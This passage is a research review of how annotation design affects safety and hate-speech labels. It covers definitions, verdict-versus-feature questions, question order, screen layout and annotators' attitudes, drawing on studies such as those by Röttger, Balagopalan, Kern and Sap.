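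In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to infer the rules annotators actually use by analyzing their labels. They compiled 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and used a language model to detect which ones appear in each text. For each annotator, they then fitted a simple model that predicts an "unsafe" label from the concepts present. On labels from language models, the predictions were right more than 80% of the time. They also applied the method to human ratings of chatbot conversations, where it pointed to places where annotators had misread the instructions or the policy was unclear. In a prescriptive project, the method could show whether annotators rely on the features named in the guidelines.

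Some projects also build agreement into the procedure. For *HateDay* (2024), a dataset meant to represent a single day on Twitter, researchers had annotators study extensive guidelines and label 100 practice posts. They repeated the exercise until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7, and only then gave each annotator 20,000 tweets. This is sensible training, but it means that annotators had to reach high agreement before the real work began, and they may have done so partly by learning how their colleagues interpret the rules. The annotators in the Röttger experiment had no such practice rounds, which makes their 93.7% agreement more impressive.

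### A short definition is not enough

An earlier German experiment also found that a short definition does little to improve agreement. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) collected tweets from early 2016 about the refugee crisis, using hashtags that people could use insultingly. The researchers first labeled the tweets themselves, and their alpha was only 0.38 even though they knew the definitions in the literature.

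Fifty-six people completed one of two online surveys, to which they had been randomly assigned. Everyone saw the same 20 tweets in random order. One group saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and above every tweet, and was asked to judge by it. The other group saw no definition and was asked for a personal opinion. Both groups also answered whether Twitter should ban each tweet and rated how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

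| | With definition (25 people) | Without definition (31 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | 0.26 |
| Should be banned | 32.6% | 17.6% | 0.01 |
| Average offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Both groups also tended to label the same tweets as hate speech. Ross and colleagues found a correlation of 0.895 between the shares of people who called each tweet hate speech with and without the definition. The correlation can be this high even if hate-speech labels become more or less common overall, so the fall of almost eight points may be real. With groups this small, it could also easily be chance.

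Twitter's definition left a lot for annotators to decide. It prohibited promoting violence against people, or directly attacking or threatening them, because of characteristics such as ethnicity, national origin or religion. Refugees were not on the list. An annotator reading a hostile tweet about refugees had to decide whether it was about their origin or religion, and whether it amounted to an attack. Ross and colleagues cite the claim that refugees "will live off our money" as clearly a generalization but not clearly hate speech.

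It is hard to tell whether people who disagree about such a tweet read the words differently or have different values. Oesterling and colleagues note that there is often no clear line between the two, because clarifying an ambiguous policy usually means making a value judgment, such as deciding whether a hate-speech rule protects refugees.

The definition had its clearest effect on the next question, about bans, to which it didn't directly apply. People who saw the definition were almost twice as likely to want a tweet banned. Their answers to the hate-speech and ban questions differed in only 18 of 500 cases (3.6%). Without the definition, at least 22.7% of answers must have differed, because people called 40.3% of tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly aligned their own opinion with the definition. They may instead have taken the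 second question to be about whether Twitter's rules, which they had just read, prohibited the tweet.

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, also asked the same people both questions, but the answers differed more. They collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten Arab annotators judged each post by Facebook's published standards and by personal opinion. About 60% found no violation of the standards, while 71% thought the post needed no moderation. The share who objected to a post was therefore about 11 points lower when they judged by personal opinion.

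The gap between the annotators and Facebook was much larger. Facebook had removed every one of these posts for breaking its standards, yet only about 40% of annotators saw a violation. Users supplied the posts, so the sample may overrepresent removals that people considered unfair. Facebook may also have relied on automated filters, or on internal guidance more detailed than its public standards. Still, different people, or a company's software, can apply the same published rules and reach different labels.

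*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* cites a 2023 study by Parmar and colleagues in which guidelines with different levels of detail led to significantly different labels, but more detail did not necessarily help. The value of added detail probably depends on whether it covers the cases that annotators find hard.

### Replacing one verdict with smaller questions

Researchers can avoid asking annotators about hate speech at all, instead of writing a better definition of it. In *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues describe a pilot of this approach for MaNeCo, a collection of comments from a Maltese newspaper's website. They divided 24 people, mostly academics and students, into two groups of 12 balanced for age and gender, but don't say whether the assignment was random.

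Both groups labeled 15 comments. The yes/no group decided whether each one was hate speech, using the definition in Malta's Criminal Code. The other group judged whether each comment's attitude was positive, negative or neutral and, if it was negative, whether it targeted an individual or a group. They then identified how the writer had expressed that attitude, for example through an insult, stereotyping, a suggestion or a threat. Assimakopoulos and colleagues turned these answers into a yes/no label themselves. They define hate speech as a negative comment that targets a minority group or its members and contains a suggestion or a threat.

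Agreement was 76.8% in the yes/no group and 84.6% for the labels derived from the smaller questions. Assimakopoulos and colleagues report that Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.69, and that Randolph's kappa, a variant that assumes annotators choosing at random would use each label equally often, rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

The values for Fleiss' kappa and Randolph's kappa appear to have been switched. With two labels, chance agreement in Randolph's kappa is 50%, so observed agreement of 76.8% gives (0.768 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.54, and 84.6% gives 0.69, but these values are listed for Fleiss' kappa. Fleiss' kappa can't be higher than Randolph's here, because its chance agreement for two labels is never below 50%. The true Fleiss values are probably 0.48 and 0.58, a gain of 0.10 instead of 0.15.

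With only 15 comments, even this gain is fragile. An even split on two comments in one condition and unanimous agreement on them in the other would account for nearly all of the difference in percentage agreement. The corrected kappas also suggest that the average label moved, since they imply that the rarer label made up about a third of the labels in the yes/no group and about a quarter of the derived labels.

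The pilot compares a broad legal definition with a set of narrower questions. Both groups had rules to apply, so it does not test opinion against rules. Part of the gain comes from how the researchers combined the answers. Annotators agreed fairly well on a comment's attitude and target but much less on how the writer had expressed that attitude. If one annotator saw an insult and another saw stereotyping, neither answer made the comment hate speech, so their disagreement did not appear in the final label.

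*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) compared personal opinion with written rules that split the judgment into smaller questions. It used 400 tweets from the Davidson corpus, which Röttger and colleagues also used. Two annotators gave their own opinion on whether each tweet was toxic or offensive. Two others, after five hours of training, decided whether the tweet was directed at someone else and scored its aggression, with one point for a slur or an aggressive verb and half a point for an intensifier such as a rhetorical question. Under these rules, a tweet was toxic only if it was both aggressive and directed at someone else, so a tweet swearing about the writer's own bad luck would not count.

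The pair without criteria agreed on 76.5% of tweets and the trained pair on 92.5%, close to the 73.9% and 93.7% that Röttger and colleagues found. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.75. This increase was much smaller than in the Röttger experiment because the pair without criteria used the two labels more evenly, which put their agreement further above chance.

This is a weak replication because the annotators changed along with the instructions. The annotators without criteria were a marketing student and a linguistics student, while both trained annotators were graduate students in linguistics. The trained annotators also spent longer on the labeling itself, seven and eight hours compared with four and four and a half. One of them said a group discussion had made other interpretations apparent. Hou's comparison can't separate the effect of the criteria from the effects of expertise, time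 and discussion.

In Hou's experiment, unlike Röttger's, the average label clearly changed. Hou reports how well each annotator agreed with the others and with the corpus's original labels, most of which mark the tweets as offensive. These figures imply that the annotators without criteria called about 54% and 66% of the tweets toxic, and the trained ones about 81% and 82%. This is surprising, because Hou designed the criteria partly to stop annotators from treating harmless slang and swearing as toxic. A comment from one trained annotator may help explain the increase. This annotator found that how a phrase was used hardly mattered, because anything that some people would see as aggressive counted as aggressive. If the trained annotators generally worked this way, the criteria did replace their own judgment, but may have led them to label more tweets toxic than Hou intended.

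### The attitudes that nobody compared

None of these studies compares annotators with different attitudes under different instructions. Röttger and colleagues recorded nothing about the annotators beyond their age eligibility, location and gender, and they don't report men's and women's labels separately. Ross and colleagues asked about political orientation, migration background and views on the refugee situation, but their published results don't break the labels down by any of these.

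The agreement figures set an upper limit on some differences. The gap between men and women would be largest if all disagreement in a Röttger group came from tweets that the ten men labeled one way and the ten women the other. Such tweets could make up at most 12% of the total in the rules group and almost 50% in the opinion group. So under the detailed rules, men and women differed by at most 12 percentage points on the average tweet, and the same limit applies to any other split of the group into two equal halves. The real gap could also have been close to zero in both groups, which would mean there was no gender difference for the rules to remove.

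The Maltese pilot gives a small sign that annotators' attitudes can influence even a structured task. After the labeling, some participants told Assimakopoulos and colleagues that they had found it hard to distance themselves from what a commenter thought, and had been tempted to mark a comment as negative when it opposed their own view. They had this difficulty with the question about the comment's attitude, which the researchers describe as somewhat subjective.

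*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a far larger dataset, contains most of what a proper test would need. Its 4,309 participants, from 21 countries, rated how offensive social media comments were on a five-point scale. Half saw a definition of "extremely offensive" language (vulgar or hurtful language meant to insult a person or group), while the other half relied on their own idea of offensiveness. Everyone also completed a questionnaire about moral values, such as loyalty, purity and respect for authority.

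Davani and colleagues use these data to study differences between regions and between people with different moral values, but they don't report whether the definition changed the ratings or narrowed those differences. They also don't say how they decided who would see it, which would matter for any comparison. The definition covered only the top of the scale, so it gave annotators even less guidance than the definitions that failed to raise agreement in the German and British experiments. If moral values predicted ratings equally well with and without the definition, that would fit the idea that annotators' attitudes influence their ratings about as much when they get a brief definition as when they are asked for their opinion.

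## Asking for facts, asking for a verdict, and changing the order of questions

In the hate-speech experiments, annotators labeled the same posts but differed in how much of a rule they saw. Labels can also change when the rule stays the same and only the question changes. A school with a dress code could ask annotators whether the outfit in a photo breaks the code, or it could ask only whether the skirt is short and apply the code itself. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the second method flags more violations.

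### Three features and one rule

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four fictional codes. Each listed three features, and an object with any one of them broke the code.

| Setting | What annotators saw | Features that break the code |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meals | Photos of food | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
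| Pets | Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comments | Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language |

One group of annotators said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a single "yes" as a violation, which gave the factual-feature labels. Another group read the code, gave a yes-or-no judgment on whether the object broke it (the verdict label), and then marked the features that justified the answer. Each setting had 2,000 objects, and each object received labels from 20 people in each condition. The 3,373 participants came from the United States and Canada and took part through Mechanical Turk.

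If people only checked for the features and applied the code, both groups would find the same share of violations. In all four settings, the factual-feature labels implied more violations than the verdicts did. The difference averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets.

Balagopalan and colleagues also report the average gap per object regardless of direction, which ranges from about 10 points for clothing and comments to 20 for meals and pets. Chance accounts for a good deal of this gap. If a fifth of all annotators would see a violation under either question, two random groups of 20 would still differ by about 10 points on a typical object. The excess in one direction is better evidence because chance differences between groups tend to cancel out over 2,000 objects.

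The share of individual objects with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. It rose to 63% for contested meals, where at least 20% of the factual-feature labels differed from the rest. The researchers used a 5% significance level, so up to 5% of objects could pass the test by chance, and the 3.5% for comments is not evidence that the labels for any particular comment changed. The test could also miss real changes, because with 20 people per group, a gap must be roughly 30 percentage points to be significant.

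The annotator pool was only approximately the same in both conditions. Balagopalan and colleagues released batches for one condition after another, and blocked people who had finished one condition from taking another in the same setting. Among annotators who gave their gender, women made up 56% of the clothing group that labeled features and 40% of the group that gave verdicts. For meals, the imbalance was reversed, at 41% and 53%. Since the feature questions produced more violations in both settings, the mix of men and women is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers also report that the effect remained when they controlled for demographic differences.

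### Why verdicts were more lenient

Arithmetic could explain part of the gap. Someone who wrongly says "yes" to 5% of feature questions will, over three questions, wrongly produce a violation about 14% of the time, while a person who gives a verdict answers only one question and has one chance to make a mistake. But the groups also differed on the features themselves. For 11 of the 12 features, annotators who could see the code were less likely to say that the feature was present. Giving a verdict first may have influenced these answers too, because someone who has just said that a meal is acceptable may hesitate to add that it is high in sugar.

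Missing context could also explain the gap. "High skin exposure" may mean one thing in an office and another at a party, and only the verdict group knew what the clothes were for. The researchers tested this by having a third group label the features with a hint about the purpose, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". These annotators' labels still differed significantly from the verdicts. For meals and pets, the hint did not significantly change the average label. For comments, it raised the share with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%. A one-line hint gives less information than a full code, but these results make it unlikely that missing context explains most of the gap.

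Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge. A mistaken description is merely wrong, whereas a mistaken verdict may harm someone. Statistical decision theory expresses this as a threshold. If C₁ is the cost of a false accusation, C₂ the cost of missing a violation, and p the annotator's estimate of the probability that the object breaks the rule, the annotator should report a violation when

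p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for labeling an object a violation is a 50% probability that it is one. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%, and every object between 50% and 75% changes from a violation to a pass. Clear cases would keep the same label, which is consistent with the larger differences on contested objects.

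Concern for the accused explains the pattern across settings less well. It should matter most for people's clothes and comments, yet the gap was larger for plates of food and photos of dogs. The features for food and dogs may have been vaguer, which would leave more close calls. Annotators may also have interpreted the code according to its purpose. Someone who thinks a sugar rule is meant to keep desserts out of schools may pass a bowl of sweetened cereal without feeling lenient. The experiment can't distinguish mercy from this kind of interpretation. Balagopalan and colleagues call for further experiments that vary how subjective the features are, which could help because a precise feature, such as a limit of 20 grams of sugar, would leave little to interpret.

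Two further checks by Balagopalan and colleagues narrow the possible explanations. In the first, they asked whether objects complied with the code instead of whether they violated it, and found no significant difference. Such changes can matter in survey research, where, as Kern and colleagues note, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television and whether it should "allow" them. In the second check, Balagopalan and colleagues had annotators consider the features before giving the verdict instead of afterward, and again found no significant difference. In a classic jury study they cite, however, jurors were less likely to convict if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act. Both checks used only a subsample of the objects, so they might have missed small effects.

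### Stricter labels make stricter models

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label, then tested them all on verdict labels for objects the models had not seen. The models trained on factual-feature labels were less accurate and produced more false positives, predicting violations where annotators who were asked for a verdict saw none.

On average, switching from verdict to factual-feature labels reduced accuracy by as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data, or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, replacing a small language model trained on factual-feature labels with a larger one trained on the same labels improved accuracy by 2.12%, while training the small model on verdict labels instead improved it by 5.54%. However, the results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and for some models the difference was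 not significant in the stricter of two tests.

These figures depend on treating verdicts as correct. That makes sense if a system is supposed to reproduce the decisions people would make, as Balagopalan and colleagues assume. A school that wants its sugar rule applied exactly as written could object that the annotators who gave verdicts were too lenient. The researchers leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first and apply logic to them, or to judge first and then justify the judgment.

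In this experiment, the extra violations came from the researchers' decision to ask annotators about features and derive the verdict from their answers. The codes were the same for both kinds of label, and annotators from the same pool were more lenient when asked for a verdict. Someone who saw only the finished model might wrongly blame its strictness on harsh rules or harsh annotators.

Developers still like this approach, partly because direct verdicts can be unreliable. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that annotators agreed on whether an AI agent had complied with a policy in only 65% to 74% of cases. It proposes turning each clause of the policy into a condition that a program can check against the record of the agent's actions, and treating clauses open to interpretation separately. That separation is sensible, since "the agent issued a refund without approval"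 requires much less judgment than "high skin exposure".

Deriving labels mechanically doesn't guarantee agreement, either. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), two annotators answered factual questions about court rulings, such as whether a ruling called a lawyer's statement wrong, and fixed rules turned their answers into labels. The labels matched for only 6 of 10 rulings (kappa 0.42). That sample is tiny, but it shows that people may still have to decide what counts as a yes even when a question looks factual. In the Maltese hate-speech pilot, smaller questions did raise agreement. The experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues suggests that derived labels may also have a different average from direct verdicts.

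### Two meanings of "descriptive"

Balagopalan and colleagues call labels for factual features "descriptive" and verdict labels "normative". Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" for labels that record the annotator's own opinion and "prescriptive" for labels that apply a written rule. The two distinctions are independent. "Is this skirt short?" and "Is the hem more than ten centimeters above the knee?" are both questions about a factual feature, but only the second gives the annotator a standard. A verdict can likewise rest on the annotator's own idea of suitable clothing or on a dress code.

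Balagopalan and colleagues say that both of Röttger's approaches are "descriptive" in their sense, because both ask about subjective facts, and that the prescriptive approach does not include direct judgments about whether something violates a policy. Calling the opinion question descriptive is reasonable, since it involves no rule. The label is harder to accept for the group that had to use detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech.

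| | Feature questions (Balagopalan) | Detailed guidelines (Röttger) | Verdict question (Balagopalan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator sees the whole rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator combines its parts into one answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Question mentions breaking a rule | No | No | Yes |

Röttger's rules group resembles the verdict condition on two of these three points. They differ on the third because a post can meet the criteria for hate speech without anyone having said that hate speech is forbidden. This difference matters if annotators are lenient because they are finding someone guilty, but it shouldn't matter if they are lenient because they interpret a rule as a whole.

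An experiment could settle the question by giving two random groups the same guidelines and asking one whether posts meet the criteria and the other whether they break the rules. The German experiment hints that consequences matter, because people who saw no definition were much more willing to call a tweet hate speech than to ban it. But they were giving opinions, so the result may not hold for annotators who apply a rule.

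The remark is even less fair to prescriptive labeling in general than to that one prompt, because prescriptive labels often serve content moderation, where the usual label is a verdict on whether a post violates the company's policy. Balagopalan and colleagues add that guidelines should specify the question as well as the rule, because annotators applying the same rule give different labels when they report features than when they judge violations.

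### The same definitions on different screens

Annotators asked for a verdict at least learn that there is a rule and that breaking it matters. Kern and colleagues changed even less, varying only the layout of the labeling task. Their 917 annotators, recruited in the United States through Prolific, all read the same tutorial with definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and were then randomly assigned to one of five layouts. In each layout, three annotators labeled each of 3,000 tweets from the Davidson corpus.

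| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

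The share labeled hate speech varied by 6.7 points and the share labeled offensive by 7.4. These ranges are too wide to be due to random differences between groups of about 180 people. Some of the smaller differences are less certain. With two screens per tweet, asking about hate speech first raised its share by 1.4 points, which Kern and colleagues report as clearly significant (t = 5.93). That value looks too high, because t is only about 2 even if every label is treated as independent, and each annotator contributed up to 50 labels.

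The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect either that some annotators ticked one box and moved on, though they could tick both, or that seeing the two categories side by side made people overthink the distinction. They can't tell which, and say they should have tested a version with the options reversed.

The tutorial may have contributed. It defined offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements of hate speech, but said that some tweets contain both. An annotator who took the definition literally would tick only "hate speech" for a hateful tweet. This reading is easier to adopt when both boxes are on the same screen than when the question about offensive language is on a separate screen. If the tutorial did contribute, the layout mattered partly because the guidelines were unclear about whether to tick both boxes.

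When annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, each label was more common if it came in the first pass, by 1.7 points for hate speech and 4.6 for offensive language. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as the cause but did not test for it. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), summarizes a follow-up study in which annotators became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on.

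### No advantage on the home layout

Kern and colleagues also trained a classifier on each layout's labels for 2,250 tweets, then tested it on every layout's labels for the other 750. The classifiers showed no advantage on test labels from their own layout, as they should have if a layout had given annotators a distinct idea of hate speech. Some sets of test labels were easier to predict than others, whichever layout the training labels came from.

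This suggests that layouts changed how readily and consistently annotators applied a label more than which tweets seemed worst to them. The classifiers' predictions support this reading. For hate speech, alpha was 0.75 to 0.84 between the predictions of classifiers trained on different layouts, but only 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels from different layouts. Majority labels from three people are noisy enough that two sets of three annotators would often disagree even on identical screens, but training averages out much of that noise.

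This helps explain the contrast with *Judging facts, judging norms*, where classifiers did better when the training question matched the test question, but changing the question had also shifted the average label by up to 20 points. The shift was smaller for comments, and the evidence that matching helped was weaker.

A change in how readily raters choose an answer would affect a preference model even if their sense of quality stayed the same. Suppose a layout change moved the share of raters who choose one chatbot answer from 26.8% to 33.5%, the range Kern and colleagues found for hate speech. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in scores would then shift by about 0.3 points. These experiments tested only labels for single tweets, so it is still unknown whether layouts affect comparisons between two answers this much.

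### Questions that annotators can skip

An earlier experiment, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), seemed to find a much larger effect of question order. In it, 1,007 people labeled the same 20 tweets, according to slides with preliminary results, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022). Kern and colleagues report the shares for each version. The last column here is 100% minus those shares and consists mostly of tweets that annotators considered neither hateful nor offensive.

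| Version | Hate speech | Offensive only | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen with a single choice | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech question first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language question first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Putting the hate speech question first raised the share of tweets labeled as hate speech by 7.3 points compared with the reverse order. But the answer that saved work also changed with the order. When the hate speech question came first, annotators who answered "yes" were done with the tweet, while "no" led to a second question. When the offensive language question came first, "no" finished the tweet and "yes" led to the second question. Annotators in a hurry therefore had a reason to call more tweets hateful in the first version and more tweets harmless in the second, and the shares moved in those directions.

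Survey researchers use the term motivated misreporting when people learn which answers trigger more questions and avoid giving them. In Kern and colleagues' study, everyone with two screens had to answer both questions, so no answer could save them work. The effect of order on hate speech labels was 1.4 points, smaller than in the earlier study. The two studies used different tweets and annotators, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the earlier effect came from annotators avoiding extra questions.

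The order of the tweets may matter more. In the same slides, a middle group of tweets was labeled hate speech 51% of the time after less hateful tweets and 33% of the time after more hateful ones. This 18-point gap is more than twice the largest layout effect that Kern and colleagues found, but it comes from a preliminary analysis of a handful of tweets.

Projects usually handle order effects by showing each annotator the items in a different random order. This keeps order from biasing the average label but turns its effect into disagreement between annotators. One annotator sees a tweet after something vile and lets it pass, while another sees it after small talk and calls it hateful, so they appear to have different standards. Röttger and colleagues avoided this by showing everyone the tweets in the same order, so contrast with earlier tweets could shift the labels but not explain why annotators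 disagreed.

### What is left to call rater values

When labels still vary after a developer has fixed the definitions, the cause may be the screen layout rather than the raters' values. The layout experiment shows that two datasets whose hate-speech shares differ by six points could come from people with the same range of views who read the same definitions on different screens. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalyzed the 44,900 human labels and found that the usual margin of error misses most of this uncertainty. Once they included differences between layouts, the variance of the estimated shares was 13 to 15 times as large as they would expect from sampling 3,000 tweets.

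Annotators' personal tendencies do not obviously have larger effects than these. According to the 2022 slides, annotators explain 3% of the variability in labels. If that figure applies to a hate speech label that annotators use about 42% of the time, individual rates typically differ from the average by 8 or 9 points, which is close to the range across layouts. The 3% also covers every stable difference between people, including how well they know English slang. Beck reports that people whose first language was not English labeled significantly fewer tweets as hateful, which may reflect their comprehension more than their values.

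Comparisons between groups are safer when everyone uses the same layout. If conservatives and liberals see identical screens and still label tweets differently, the screen alone can't be the reason. Reiter and colleagues point out that this protection fails if the layout affects the groups differently. A group that tires sooner, for instance, would show a wider gap late in the task. Kern and colleagues left the interaction between layouts and annotators' characteristics to later work.

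Some answers may not reflect a settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research showing that people often answer survey questions without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They argue that developers should check whether raters' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. In their analysis of feedback data, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain all of these reversals.

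An opinion formed on the spot can still draw on a person's values, but the task influences which ones come to mind. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people who went through a step designed to bring lived experience into their labeling with 44 who did not. The step raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12. Ratings rose from 2.88 to 3.16 among people with relevant lived experience and from 2.68 to 3.08 among those without it. The increase was, if anything, larger in the second group, so a higher rating is weak evidence that a rater has lived through something relevant.

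Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether a person's answers stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. By that standard, a label that stays the same when the screen layout changes is more likely to reflect the rater's values than one that depends on the layout. But consistent answers can also come from how a rater interprets a word. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will pass every repeat test, yet their disagreement might disappear if the guidelines specified which meaning to use.

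## How annotators' attitudes show in labels when opinion is asked for

To learn how annotators' values affect their labels, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured both in *Annotators with Attitudes*, which reports two studies of how people in the United States judge offensive posts. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with about six ratings per post. Both studies asked for people's own perceptions. Sap and colleagues chose not to impose a definition of toxicity or hate speech, noting that annotators in earlier work, including the German experiment by Ross and colleagues, still disagreed widely when given one.

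### Fifteen posts and seven attitude scales

The first study used five anti-Black posts, five posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five posts with swearwords. No post belonged to more than one type, so the anti-Black posts contained no swearing. One anti-Black post read "Where is white history month?" and another read "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference".

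Participants rated how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist they thought it was. Sap and colleagues averaged the first two ratings into an offensiveness score because they were closely correlated. Half of that score is therefore a guess about how other readers would react, which annotators given the opinion prompt in the Röttger experiment were told to disregard. The racism rating is a purer measure of personal opinion.

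After the ratings, participants completed seven attitude scales, answering each question from 1 to 5. The racist-beliefs scale came from an established questionnaire, the Modern Racism Scale. One of its statements is that discrimination against racial minorities "is no longer a problem in the United States". Sap and colleagues wrote the language-purism scale themselves to measure the belief that there is one correct way to use English.

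These are the correlations with each person's average rating of the five anti-Black posts:

| | Offensiveness | Racism |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservatism | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Language purism | −0.15 | −0.17 |

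Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variance in participants' average racism ratings, and conservatism for about a fifth (these shares are squared correlations). Demographic differences were smaller. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants rated them 3.59, and the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

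### Politics or beliefs about race

The measures in the table overlap heavily. Conservatism and the racist-beliefs scale had a correlation of 0.70, so a conservative annotator's low rating might reflect either. The published correlations allow a rough separation of the two. Among people with the same score on racist beliefs, the correlation between conservatism and racism ratings shrinks from −0.44 to about −0.06, which could easily be chance. Among people with the same politics, the correlation between racist beliefs and the ratings is still about −0.41. A project that recorded only its annotators' political orientation would miss much of the effect of racist beliefs.

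*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes a similar finding from psychology. Roussos and Dovidio varied the target of the speech and found that people with stronger anti-Black prejudice were less inclined to see hate speech against Black people as a hate crime and more inclined to defend it as free speech. People with little prejudice saw hate speech as less protected when it targeted Black people than when it targeted white people.

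The correlation with racist beliefs may be so high partly because the scale and the posts address the same issues. The scale includes the statement that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve, and one of the posts is a complaint about not getting government benefits "just for being white". Someone who agrees with the statement probably has some sympathy with the post, and few people call a view racist when they share it. The order of the questions could also have strengthened the correlation, since people who had just called five such posts harmless may have wanted their answers about race to match.

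### Dialect and swearing

Attitudes were much more weakly associated with ratings of the other posts in the first study. For posts in African American English, racism ratings correlated at 0.09 with racist beliefs and at 0.08 with conservatism, though the correlation with conservatism was just short of significance. Offensiveness ratings were not significantly associated with any attitude, and Black and white participants did not differ significantly. People generally found these posts inoffensive, which left little variation for attitudes to explain.

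For posts with swearwords, offensiveness ratings rose with traditionalism (0.25), conservatism (0.17) and language purism (0.11). Conservative participants therefore tended to be more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing, so a single scale of strictness cannot describe both tendencies.

The second study came closer to an ordinary labeling project. Sap and colleagues assigned each post to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators, and replaced each attitude scale with one question. They report these coefficients:

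| | Anti-Black: offensive | Anti-Black: racist | African American English: offensive | African American English: racist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.13 | −0.19 | 0.13 (near) | n.s. |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.12 (near) | 0.15 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Support for free offensive speech | n.s. | −0.14 (near) | n.s. | 0.22 |
| Traditionalism | n.s. | n.s. | 0.14 | 0.11 (near) |
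| Conservatism | n.s. | n.s. | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Here "n.s." means not significant and "near" means a p-value between 0.05 and 0.075. Conservatism is no longer significantly associated with ratings of anti-Black posts, but there were only 113 such posts, compared with 270 in African American English.

In this study, the posts in African American English could also contain swearwords and slurs, so conservatives may have been reacting to the vulgarity instead of the dialect. The first study separated dialect from vulgarity and found an effect of conservatism on offensiveness ratings only for swearing. The largest coefficient Sap and colleagues report for conservatism, 0.47, is for racism ratings of posts that contain a slur many Black speakers have reclaimed.

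### Why the second study's numbers are smaller

The coefficient of −0.19 and the first study's correlation of −0.57 measure different things, so the smaller figure does not mean that racist beliefs mattered a third as much as in the first study. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale without units. The coefficient is the expected change in a single rating when the attitude score rises by one unit. If the units are scale points, an annotator who answered 5 to the racist-beliefs question would rate an anti-Black post about 0.8 points less racist than one who answered 1.

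Averaging also strengthens the association in the first study. A single rating contains a lot of random variation, much of which cancels out over five posts. If stable differences between people account for 30% of the variance in ratings of a single anti-Black post, a correlation of −0.57 with the five-post average would be only about −0.38 with one rating. Measuring an attitude with one question instead of a full scale weakens the association further.

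Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated that annotators' demographics and attitudes together explain 4.5% of the variance in the second study's ratings. Differences between the posts explain about 57%, so the annotators' characteristics account for about a tenth of the remaining variance. The true share may be higher, because Hu and Collier's model gives each characteristic one effect for all posts. If conservatism lowers ratings of anti-Black posts and raises ratings of others, the two effects partly cancel out.

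Even a tenth of the variance can matter. In the invented example of blunt and gentle chatbot replies, it amounted to a 30-point gap between the groups.

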